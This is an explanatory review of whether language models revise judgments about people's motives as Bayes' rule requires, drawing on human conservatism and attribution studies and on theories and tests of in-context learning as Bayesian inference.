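# Whether language models revise their views of people's motives as a Bayesian observer would

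## What a Bayesian observer of motives does, and how people compare

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Users often ask these programs about other people, such as why a colleague held back a report, whether a landlord means well, or what a character in a novel wants. Answering requires a motive attribution, which is a judgment about why a person acts, whether from duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm.

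Such judgments usually rest on little evidence, and later choices may count against them. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, specifies how far a judgment should then move. A Bayesian observer is an idealised judge who revises probabilities over possible motives exactly as the rule requires. Language models start any story about a person with expectations from their training, their text-trained prior. Given evidence in the prompt, they may revise those expectations as far as the rule requires, or they may revise them too little because of the prior. To find out which, researchers need to know what the ideal observer would conclude. They also need to know how people revise their views, because people wrote most of the text that the models learned from and may have passed on their own habits of judgment.

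### Bayes' rule in odds

An observer sees people's choices but not their motives, and treats a motive as a hidden cause that makes some choices more likely than others. For example, Ruth might draw up the shifts at a volunteer clinic. An observer considers two explanations for how she assigns them, concern for others and self-interest. Before seeing any of her schedules, the observer thinks it 95% probable that Ruth acts for others, which is odds of 19 to 1. This is the prior, the probability the observer assigns before seeing the evidence in question.

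Ruth then gives herself the shift that everyone wanted. Her choice bears on her motive only so far as the two motives would produce it at different rates, and the likelihood ratio measures that difference: how many times more probable the choice is under one motive than under the other. Say that a self-interested organiser takes the good shift three times as often as one who acts for others. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

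posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the observer's probability after taking the evidence into account. Since the choice favours self-interest, the odds that Ruth acts for others fall by a factor of three, from 19 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. If she does the same the following week, the probability falls to 68%. After a third week it falls to 41%, and self-interest becomes the more likely explanation for the first time.

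Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) start at 2.94 in Ruth's favour, and each self-serving choice subtracts 1.10. The probability in her favour falls by about 9, 18 and then 27 percentage points, even though each choice carries the same weight as evidence. The addition holds only if the choices are independent once the motive is fixed. If the clinic's manager had told Ruth to take all three shifts, the three rotas would amount to one piece of evidence, or hardly any.

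Suppose an observer still puts the probability at 79% after the third choice, when Bayes' rule gives 41%. The observer may have learned too little from the choices, or may have started with a stronger belief. An observer who starts at 95% and gives each choice half its proper weight in log-odds arrives at 79%. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism, which means revising a belief in the right direction but less than Bayes' rule requires. A perfect Bayesian who starts at 99% also arrives at 79%.

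| Probability that Ruth acts for others | Before | After 1 choice | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 95%, full weight | 95% | 86% | 68% | 41% | 19% |
| Prior of 95%, half weight | 95% | 92% | 86% | 79% | 68% |
| Prior of 99%, full weight | 99% | 97% | 92% | 79% | 55% |

Resistance alone therefore does not show a failure to update. An experimenter who asks only once, after the third rota, cannot tell the conservative observer from the confident one. Asking for the prior as well would distinguish them, and so would recording an answer after every choice, because each choice lowers the conservative observer's log-odds by 0.55 and the confident observer's by 1.10. Enough evidence also overcomes a strong prior. One more self-serving choice takes the confident observer to 55%, but the conservative one only to 68%.

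An observer can also revise in small steps without making any mistake in updating. Giving half weight to a likelihood ratio of 3 produces the same revision as giving full weight to a ratio of 1.73, the square root of 3. An observer who believes that kind people take the good shift fairly often will treat that choice as weak evidence and correctly revise only a little. A test of updating therefore has to fix how strong the evidence from each choice is, or measure how strong the observer thinks it is.

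None of these observers is entrenched. Entrenchment is a systematic tendency to move further towards the view already held, whatever the evidence. An entrenched observer who saw Ruth take the good shift would go above 95%, perhaps reasoning that she was sparing a colleague a long drive. Entrenchment can be detected from the direction of the change, but conservatism affects only the size, so detecting it requires a computed answer for comparison.

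### How much a choice reveals

The likelihood ratio of 3 was simply stipulated. In practice it follows from a choice rule, an assumption about how reliably people choose what they want. If Ruth invariably did what her motive recommended, a single self-serving choice would settle the matter. Most researchers instead use a rule under which people sometimes err, and err more often when little is at stake. Under this rule, the softmax, the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value to the chooser:

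P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

An option's utility is how much the chooser values it, and β measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher utility. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they take the better option nearly every time. With two options, utility affects the choice only through the difference between them. Suppose the good shift is worth 1 more than the alternative to Ruth if she is self-interested, and 1 less if she acts for others. She takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^−β) in the first case and 1/(1 + e^β) in the second, and the ratio of the first to the second is e^β.

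A likelihood ratio of 3 corresponds to a β of about 1.1, at which a self-interested Ruth takes the good shift 75% of the time and an altruistic Ruth 25%. If β is 2, each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4, and three choices bring the observer from 95% to below 5%. If β is 0.5, the same three choices leave the observer at 81%, even though the prior, the rotas and the updating rule are the same. An observer who overestimates how consistently people act, as language models seem to do, will therefore over-react to every choice even while following Bayes' rule.

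Under this formula, an observer also learns more from a choice that requires a greater sacrifice. If the good shift were worth 2 more to one Ruth and 2 less to the other, the likelihood ratio would rise from 3 to e^(2β) = 9.

β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product, and this causes a deeper difficulty. Halve β and double every utility, and no choice probability changes. Reverse the sign of both, and again nothing changes: a Ruth who wants to help and reliably does the opposite of what she wants fills in the rota exactly like a Ruth who wants the good shift and takes it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what the person values, and a planner, which is the procedure (biases included) that turns those values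 into behaviour. They then grant the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is generally not the right one. Among the simplest explanations are that the person values nothing and runs through fixed motions, or that the person values exactly the acts he or she performs. The account with both signs reversed is about as simple as the one a sensible judge would give. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour. The observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly sensible conduct. The choice rule in Ruth's case is one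 such assumption. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being selfish and who is being foolish.

### Conservatism in people

The study of human updating began with tasks that had an indisputable likelihood ratio. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues showed people coloured chips from a container and asked how likely the chips were to have come from that container rather than another. Suppose one container holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, a second holds the reverse, and a coin toss decides which one the experimenter uses. The experimenter draws twelve chips, putting each back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red container by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four surplus reds leave odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1,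 which is a probability of 97%.

People revise their views much less than this. In the chapter *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards (2013) gives a rule of thumb that participants need between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. By that rule, participants would answer between 66% and 84% after the twelve draws, and an observer who should have reached 41% about Ruth would still be between 79% and 91%. The half-weight observer in the table is at the mild end of this range.

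Edwards attributed most of the shortfall to misaggregation, meaning that people understand what each chip indicates by itself but combine the evidence from several chips badly. An experimenter can test any judge, human or not, for this problem by asking separately what a single choice reveals and what the whole record reveals, then checking where the answers go wrong.

Early results count against another natural explanation for conservatism, that people are attached to their initial view. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, varied the prior, the number of draws and the diagnostic value of each draw across three experiments. Neither the prior nor the amount of data affected the degree of conservatism, but participants came closer to Bayes' rule when each draw was less diagnostic. If people had been defending their first opinion, conservatism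 should have grown with the strength of that opinion.

Later work complicates this. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, reviewed experiments in economics and psychology and found overwhelming evidence that people infer too little from the signals they receive, even from small samples. He also found that people give too little weight to their priors, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The two errors can offset each other, so a single comparison with the correct answer can miss both. For example, an observer of Ruth who gives half weight to the prior log-odds and half weight to the whole record of choices would be at 72% after one choice, well below the correct 86%, and would seem to have revised too far. After three choices, the same observer would be at 46%, close to the correct 41%, and would seem nearly perfect.

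Benjamin also reviews prior-biased updating, in which people move less when a signal points against the hypothesis they already favour. This is closer to the worry about language models and first impressions, and it fits poorly with the indifference to priors that Phillips and Edwards reported. Where the prior lies on the scale also seems to matter. *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* (2018) plots the size of people's updates against their starting beliefs and shows that they updated less than the Bayesian benchmark after both positive and negative signals, except when they began with the most extreme beliefs. Bayes' rule calls for large changes in probability at intermediate priors and small ones near the ends, but people's changes were more uniform. Ordinary conservatism is therefore a less safe prediction for a strong prior like Ruth's 95%, which lies towards the end of the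 scale.

All this evidence concerns chips, signals and feedback. Benjamin explicitly excludes biases in beliefs about other people and their behaviour, where social psychologists have long argued that people make the opposite error.

### Reading too much into persons

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. The essay either defended or attacked Castro, and an exam question printed above it showed whether the writer had chosen the side or the instructor had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

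When the writer had chosen freely, the average estimates were 59.6 for the favourable essay and 17.4 for the hostile one. When the instructor had assigned the side, they were 44.1 and 22.9. The assignment halved the gap between the two essays, from 42 points to 21, so readers did take it into account. But the assignment appeared to explain the essay completely, and if it did, the gap should have vanished. Jones and Harris concluded that people do consider circumstances and prior probabilities, though perhaps less than a rational analysis would require. Readers also disagreed a good deal with one another. Among the ten students who read a favourable essay with an assigned side, some took the essay more or less at face value and others dismissed it almost entirely.

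Psychologists named the tendency the correspondence bias, and dozens of experiments reproduced it. Jones later explained it by anchoring, in which an initial value influences a later judgment. On his account, readers start from what the essay says and then correct too little for the fact that its position was assigned. The best-known account goes further and says people make a "fundamental attribution error", a general failure to recognize how strongly situations affect behavior.

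The accusation depends on the premise that an instruction fully determines what a student writes. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, replaced that premise with a probabilistic one. In their model, the log-odds of an act are the sum of contributions from the situation and the person's disposition. Their example is a visitor who puts money in a museum's donation jar. If 73% of visitors donate when nobody is watching, the average disposition contributes 1. If 92% donate when a guard is watching, the guard adds 1.5.

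An observer can run the model backwards to estimate how generous a particular donor is. Walker and colleagues start from a population that is evenly split and centred on zero. A donation without any pressure raises the estimate of the donor's generosity to 0.39. A donation despite strong discouragement raises it to 0.75, and one under heavy pressure to give raises it to only 0.08. The last figure is still above zero because a very ungenerous person would have refused even under that pressure. An observer is therefore right to infer something about a donor's character whenever the donor could have refused.

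Students asked to write an essay for one side can refuse, so an assigned essay is still some evidence of the writer's views. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, cite a 1980 experiment in which only about 67% of students complied with a request to argue for a controversial policy. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the writer supports Castro, and that all supporters but only 67% of opponents would write a pro-Castro essay on request. The essay then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that the writer is a supporter to 60%. If 85% of opponents would comply, the probability rises to 54%, and if 98% would, it stays close to 50%. In their simulations, Walker and colleagues found that an ideal reader would ignore an assigned essay almost completely only if compliance exceeded 98%.

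The same model explains results that a simple bias towards character cannot. In a 1982 study, participants who knew a writer's opinion had to judge how much pressure the writer was under. They inferred pressure in the direction of the essay even when the writer's opinion was enough to explain what was written, so they over-attributed the essay to the situation. Half-hearted compliance can reveal more about a motive than a refusal to comment would. In another experiment, readers took a feeble argument for an assigned position as a sign that the writer opposed it. That inference is also sound, because a student with no opinion on the issue would have argued harder when told to.

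Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for their model and did not fit them to the data, so their simulations show that the pattern of human answers is reasonable, but not whether its size is right. They acknowledge that people may misjudge how constraining a particular situation is, and they warn that anyone can make a bias look rational by assuming the observer holds a convenient false belief about situations. Better evidence for their defence comes from an earlier study they describe, in which Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro experiment in 1995 and asked participants how likely various writers would be to comply. Participants assumed about 85% compliance, and their judgments of the writer were consistent with that assumption. The original experiment did not measure how much compliance readers assumed, so a 21-point gap cannot show that they over-reacted, just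 as a final answer of 79% cannot show that Ruth's observer under-reacted.

### Models of how people infer motives

If people reason from choices to hidden causes, a model built on Bayes' rule and a choice rule should predict their judgments. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, using goals, which are simpler than motives. Planning means finding actions that achieve a goal efficiently, and inverse planning means inferring the goal from the actions. The observer uses a softmax rule with the parameter β to work out how probable the actions would be under each possible goal, then applies Bayes' rule.

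Sixteen participants in their first experiment watched a dot, which they took to be an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. They were uncertain at first and grew confident once the path made sense for only one goal. Their ratings also depended on which routes the dot had passed up. When a gap in the wall led straight to goal B and the dot went around the wall anyway, participants thought B much less likely than when the dot took the same path around a solid wall. Inferences about motives depend on the available alternatives in the same way. If nobody else could have worked the good shift, we learn little about Ruth from her taking it.

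The model that best matched these ratings let the goal change along the way. Under that assumption, old evidence gradually loses its value, since the dot (or the person) may have been after something else at the time. If Ruth's motive has a one-in-ten chance of flipping between rotas, the probability that she now acts for others is 29% after three self-serving choices, compared with 41% if her motive is fixed. An observer who seems to over-react may therefore be assuming that motives change. People's accuracy in judging change is mixed. In one recent experiment, they watched a series of red and blue signals and estimated the probability that the source had switched. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports both over-reaction and under-reaction within that task.

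*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals. Its observer watches one agent affect another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box, and infers whether the first is helping or hindering. This is close to judging whether someone acts out of concern for others or with intent to harm.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of motives themselves, with its Utility Bayesian Model. In the game it studies, one player, the chooser, picks between two ways of dividing points with a passive partner. The model's observer assigns probabilities to continuous weights rather than sorting choosers into types. These weights represent how much the chooser values their own points and the partner's, and, in fuller versions, how much the chooser dislikes being behind or ahead. After each choice, the observer raises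 the probability of combinations of weights that made the choice likely and lowers the probability of the others. The revised distribution becomes the prior for the next round.

Many choices in this game don't help an observer tell the relevant motives apart. If an option gives the chooser 4 points and takes 2 from the partner, a selfish chooser would want it, but so would a spiteful one or one who wants the largest total. Only the last would want an option that takes 2 points from the chooser and gives the partner 4. A choice counts as evidence of self-interest against a reputation for kindness only if a kind person would probably have chosen differently.

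In the main test, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters with fixed preferences and predicted what each would do next. Stanley and colleagues scored models by their error in predicting the participants' predictions, so lower scores are better. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811. A version that never updated its prior scored 10,684, and one that used only the latest choice scored 12,058. The researchers also tested more than 15,000 versions that sorted the characters into a handful of types, and the best of these scored about 8,470. People evidently combine expectations with evidence, and distinguish motives more finely than a handful of types would allow.

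A good fit to a Bayesian model does not show that people give evidence its proper weight. Stanley and colleagues fitted each participant's prior and a temperature, the inverse of β, which represents how erratic the participant takes the chooser to be. A participant who under-weighted every choice would therefore look like a competent Bayesian who expected erratic choosers. Baker and colleagues likewise fitted β to the ratings. Both models describe the form of human inference well, but their fit cannot show whether people under-weight evidence or expect others to choose erratically. Stanley and colleagues also note that other ways of combining memory with evidence might fit.

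Their simulations do show how that opinion should change. With artificial choosers whose preferences were known exactly, the model's final estimates of altruism correlated with the truth at 0.93 to 0.95 when choosers were reliable and 0.80 to 0.84 when they were erratic. Observers learned more slowly from erratic choosers, which is the right response to noisy behaviour, and faster when they began with less certainty.

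In a second experiment, 73 students played the game with one another. Most gave their own points about nine times as much weight as a stranger's, and their predictions showed that from the start they expected others to act mainly out of self-interest. An observer with that view of strangers would start far from odds of 19 to 1 in favour of concern for others. To start there, Ruth's observer must have known something about her, or about people who volunteer at clinics.

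Human writing could therefore teach a language model to under-react to evidence about motives or to over-react to it. The urn experiments suggest that when people weigh evidence that builds up over time, their stated conclusions shift less than the evidence warrants, and a model that learned to reproduce those conclusions would under-react. When people judge character from one striking act, their writing may leave out the pressures that made the act likely, and a model trained on it would over-react. But text also records what people did after others judged them, and a model that learned from those outcomes could judge what a choice shows about someone's motives more accurately than the people who wrote about it.

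## The theory that in-context learning is Bayesian inference

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, before anyone shows it a story about Ruth, so it can learn about her only from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it amounts to applying Bayes' rule, and they were the first to propose this, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). If they are right, a language model already works much like the Bayesian observer, in that it holds a prior, treats the prompt as evidence and answers from the posterior. However, the prior in their theory is about kinds of text rather than people's motives.

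### The prompt as evidence about a text

Most documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues represent this regularity as a hidden concept. In their model of training text, a concept is drawn at random from a prior distribution for each document. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states that each produce a word, and it determines how likely one word is to follow another throughout the document. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer the document's unlabeled concept.

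A prompt gives the same kind of clue. Suppose one line states that Einstein was German, another that Gandhi was Indian, and a last line breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The complete lines are much more probable under a concept that pairs names with nationalities than under one that pairs names with occupations, so "Polish" is a better guess than "a physicist". An ideal predictor considers every concept and weights each by its posterior probability:

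P(next word | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each further example multiplies the odds between the right concept and a rival by a likelihood ratio, just as each of Ruth's rotas did. If the examples favour the right concept on average, its rivals' weights shrink exponentially, and soon only one concept contributes to the sum. The prior affects how many examples this takes.

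Prompts jump between examples in ways that training text does not, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These improbable jumps complicate the proof because they can mislead the predictor about the concept. Xie and colleagues therefore require the evidence inside each example to outweigh the error that the jumps introduce. They also assume that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, that the right concept has a prior above zero in that distribution, and that the separators between examples do not strongly favour a wrong concept. They prove that, under these conditions, the predictor's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit.

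A test of updating has to measure more than the top answer, because an observer who puts self-interest at 55% gives the same top answer as one who puts it at 99%. The theorem also describes what happens in the limit as the number of examples grows, whereas Ruth's observer had only three or four rotas. And it covers only the first stage of training, on raw text, while the assistants people use have been further trained in how to respond to users.

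Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks they trained on about ten million words and symbols of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept and when the prompts came from concepts missing from training. Both failures are expected under the theory, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero. The theory does not explain why accuracy varied by 10 to 40% across all 24 possible orders of the same four examples.

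Because real prompts are short, the speed of learning matters more than its limit. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derive a rate for tasks in which a model predicts a number from worked examples. Each prompt belongs to one of several task types, and nothing in it names the type. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

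The Bayes gap measures how far the model's predictions are from those of an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the posterior variance is the uncertainty the ideal predictor still has after seeing the examples. The equation holds for any predictor, so it cannot by itself show that a model is Bayesian. Wakayama and Suzuki support the title's claim by proving that the gap shrinks as the number and length of the training prompts grow. Their proof is for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that pays equal attention to every example.

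They also bound the error that comes from not knowing the task type. One term of the bound has the form

((1 − p) ÷ p) × e^(−Dk/2)

where p is the prior probability of the true type, k is the number of examples, and D is the least evidence, in log-odds, that an example gives on average against a wrong type. Raising the prior odds against the truth from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1 makes this term 5.2 times larger, and about 3.3/D more examples bring it back down. The delay that a strong prior causes thus grows only with the logarithm of the odds. When Wakayama and Suzuki trained a model of the GPT-2 design on a mixture of linear and non-linear tasks, its error came close, after a few examples, to that of a predictor that knew the type from the start. All this assumes prompts like those in training. If the inputs shift, the Bayes gap can grow in proportion to the shift.

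Both theories take the prior from the training data, but a network can learn more than one prior from the same data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on sequences of coloured balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns. It compared the results with a memorising predictor, which allows only the urns seen in training, and a generalising predictor, which allows any mixture of colours. If the training urns were just the two containers from Edwards's experiments, 70% and 30% red, and 90 of 100 new draws were red, the memorising predictor would assign nearly all its probability to the mostly red container. It would therefore give the next ball a 70% chance of being red, while the generalising predictor would give it 89%.

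Wurgaft and colleagues could predict their transformers' outputs almost perfectly with a weighted average of the two predictors, one memorising and one generalising. Training on more urns moved the networks towards generalising, but with an intermediate number of urns, longer training moved them back towards memorising. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule. If a language model's expectations about people work like the memorising predictor, the model could revise correctly among the kinds of people it has memorised and still never conclude that someone fits none of them.

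### How a strong prior gives way

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, carry the theory over to working language models. In their main experiments the hidden concept is a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, that the model itself may adopt. The prompt contains up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether a statement is something the assistant would say, and the assistant answers yes or no as the persona would. The researchers then ask about a new statement and record the probability of the answer that fits the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona, leaving out a term for interventions on the model's internals, is

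log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence each example carries, and α is a discount. When α is 0, every example adds the same amount of evidence, as each of Ruth's choices did. When α is above 0, later examples add less than earlier ones.

Even without a discount, the formula predicts that a strong prior will seem to hold and then collapse, because a steady change in log-odds produces an uneven change in probability. An observer who starts out 99.9% sure that Ruth acts for others, and who gives each self-serving choice its full likelihood ratio of 3, is still 97% sure after three choices. This falls to 58% after six choices and 5% after nine.

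The discount changes how much evidence it takes to overcome a strong prior. The belief reaches even odds when N equals (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), so the exponent magnifies differences between priors. In the following table, the first choice counts the same in both columns, and α = 0.5 is only an illustration.

| Prior probability that Ruth acts for others | Self-serving choices needed to pass even odds, α = 0 | The same, α = 0.5 |
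|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 8 |
| 99% | 5 | 18 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 40 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with behaviour not used to fit it, averaged over five personas. Its predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the actual ones. The larger Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples. Bigelow and colleagues tested the prior separately with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Within a limited range of strengths, steering shifted the log-odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contained, as a change of prior should.

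As with the models fitted to people's judgments, the close fit does not show whether the evidence got its proper weight. Bigelow and colleagues fitted b, γ and α to averages over many prompts, and did not separately calculate how much one narcissistic answer should count. They included the discount because earlier work had found that language models' predictions improve with context along a power law. The discount could be conservatism, or it could be sensible, because answers that share a source partly repeat one another, like three rotas dictated by the clinic's manager. The experiment also concerns how a model comes to answer as a narcissist would, which is a different task from judging that somebody else is a narcissist.

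### Order and drift

Stricter tests than curve-fitting check for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the evidence carries no information. One such property is exchangeability, which means that the same observations have the same probability and lead to the same forecast in any order. For example, if Ruth takes the good shift in two weeks out of three, an observer who starts at 95% should end at 86% no matter which week she passed it up.

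The other is the martingale property, which rules out predictable changes of mind. Before seeing any rota, the observer expects Ruth to take the good shift with probability 27.5%. If she takes it, the probability that she acts for others will fall to 86.4%, and if she doesn't, it will rise to 98.3%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is exactly 95%, the observer's current estimate. An observer who expected to be more convinced next week, whatever Ruth did, ought to be more convinced now. The Martingale Score, a measure of entrenchment, uses this reasoning.

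A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that any predictor whose forecasts are exchangeable behaves as if it held a prior over some hidden quantity and updated it by Bayes' rule. Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, so a predictor that violates that property on exchangeable data cannot be Bayesian.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) apply this test to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their motivating example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could forecast a new patient's result directly, or after inventing results for some of the missing patients. The invented results add no information, so on average they should not change the forecast. If they do, the model has treated its own output as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

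In one test, models continued sequences of random data from a known source, and their continuations were compared with those of a Bayesian reference model. After 50 zeros and ones, most models stayed within the expected range for another 25 draws, although GPT-4 left it in two of three conditions. When the continuations were 100 draws long, models left the range more often. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

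Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They relied mainly on short runs because, as they recognised, small faults accumulate over long sequences. A 1% chance of going astray at each step becomes a 63% chance over 100 steps. Their results on uncertainty bear more directly on conservatism. An observer who gives every observation half its weight needs twice as much data, but their uncertainty still falls at the Bayesian rate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than this, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few observations. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. All these models are now several generations old.

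A language model can fail tests of exchangeability and the martingale property when judging motives and still obey Bayes' rule. An observer who allows for changing goals, as Baker and colleagues' best model did, gives recent behaviour more weight than old behaviour and forecasts next year less confidently than next week, which violates both properties. The tests apply only where the source of the evidence stays fixed, as it did in the experiments with random data.

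Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers violate exchangeability and measure the effect as the extra loss, in bits, that a model incurs compared with a Bayesian predictor. When order carries no information, the expected loss for a single ordering equals the loss of the average forecast over all orderings plus a penalty for using only one. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast is the same for every ordering.

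The losses were small when evidence was plentiful. After 256 observations of zeros and ones, the model Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction, about what a forecaster loses by predicting 58% when the right figure is 50%. Its larger version lost 0.011 bits. Chlon and colleagues traced the effect of order to the part of a transformer that encodes each word's position. When they restarted the position count at every example, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, though accuracy also fell slightly. Small transformers that they trained without any position encoding showed practically no variation between orderings.

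This defence helps less with judgments about a particular person. Suppose Ruth takes the good shift in three weeks and passes it up in one, and Bayes' rule gives 68%. A model might answer 80% if the generous week comes last and 56% if it comes first. The average is right, but someone who tells the model Ruth's story only once gets one of the two wrong answers. Such stories also contain few choices, and Chlon and colleagues found larger errors when there was little evidence. With four possible symbols, the 7B model's averaged forecasts were 0.12 bits away from the Bayesian ones after 4 observations, compared with 0.005 bits after 256.

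Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested models on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly, with all the earlier answers in view. This procedure adds no new evidence, so a coherent model's average probabilities should stay constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, these averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the researchers started the list with a few answers that the model had given independently, and it shrank further when they trained the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones.

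A model's belief can be stable and still wrong. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues estimated its belief from a long run of repeated answers. Starting the run with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not the beliefs are correct. An observer who stays 95% sure of Ruth whatever she does satisfies the martingale property, and the order of the evidence doesn't affect that belief. These tests can therefore detect a model whose own output shifts its belief, but not one that ignores the evidence.

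### From the text to the person

Even if a model were an ideal Bayesian predictor of text, the accuracy of its inferences about people's motives would depend on how the documents portray their characters. Such a model would give each sentence the right weight as evidence of what kind of document the text is, and would use this to predict how the text continues.

Suppose a Christmas story opens with three scenes in which a mill owner called Pell docks a sick man's wages, refuses his sister a loan and evicts a tenant. Suppose also that half of Christmas stories are redemption tales, in which the main character acts selfishly in each early scene 90% of the time and generously in the last scene 90% of the time. The other half are realistic stories, whose main characters are equally likely to be self-interested or concerned for others. Self-interested characters act selfishly in any given scene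 75% of the time, and concerned characters 25% of the time. Before the first scene, an ideal predictor of the text would give a generous ending a probability of 70%. After the three selfish scenes, it would raise that probability to 75%, because early selfishness is more common in redemption tales than in realistic stories.

An observer of a real mill owner, starting from even odds and using the same 75% and 25%, would by then be 96% sure that he was self-interested and would see only a 27% chance that his next act would be generous. Neither the predictor nor the observer has made an error. But an experimenter who measured the model's opinion of Pell by what it expected him to do next would see that opinion rise with every selfish act and conclude that it was entrenched.

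The example also suggests a defense of the theory. Motives help to predict what characters say and do, so training on text rewards a model for tracking them. A model predicting Pell's story would benefit from representing him as selfish in the eviction scene, since it predicts that he will reform later. Asked why he evicted the tenant, it could answer "self-interest" with great confidence. In Xie and colleagues' terms, a hidden concept may include a character's motive along with the genre. Their theorem permits this but doesn't require it, because it guarantees only good next-word predictions. The model's answer therefore depends heavily on the question's wording, since "Why did he do it?" is about the motive, while "What sort of man is he?" calls for the answer that the story's narrator would give.

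Factual text can also mislead a model about how often things happen. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, points out that a model trained only on text learns about events through reports, and people do not report events in proportion to their frequency. Wu cites a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues in which text-only models' expectations about the colours of objects followed the frequencies in text more closely than they followed human judgments. A model could correct for this if it understood how writers choose what to report, but Bayes' rule does not supply that understanding. Writers probably describe betrayals and changes of heart more often than ordinary reliability, so a model whose prior is right for characters in print could overestimate how often real colleagues and landlords behave this way.

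Wu's main objection is philosophical and broader. Bayes' rule describes how to revise the probabilities of hypotheses that already have a meaning. Drawing on David Hume's account of how people come to think in terms of causes, Wu argues that correct posterior predictions do not show how a learner acquired that meaning, whether it can apply it generally, or whether it believes the conclusion. A scientist can calculate correctly with a theory she thinks is false, and a system can follow the premises of a fiction. Two systems might assign all the same probabilities while only one acts on them. By this argument, a model that revised its view of Ruth perfectly within a story might not use that view when asked whether she should hold the clinic's keys.

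General use is the easiest of these conditions to test, and Wu describes experiments in which models failed it. Models trained on facts that gave a name and then a description often could not supply the name when given the description. Hume's question about how the idea of a cause first arises matters less if we only want to know whether a model changes its judgments by the right amount. For that, it is enough to find out whether the model holds an estimate of the motive and whether its answers depend on that estimate.

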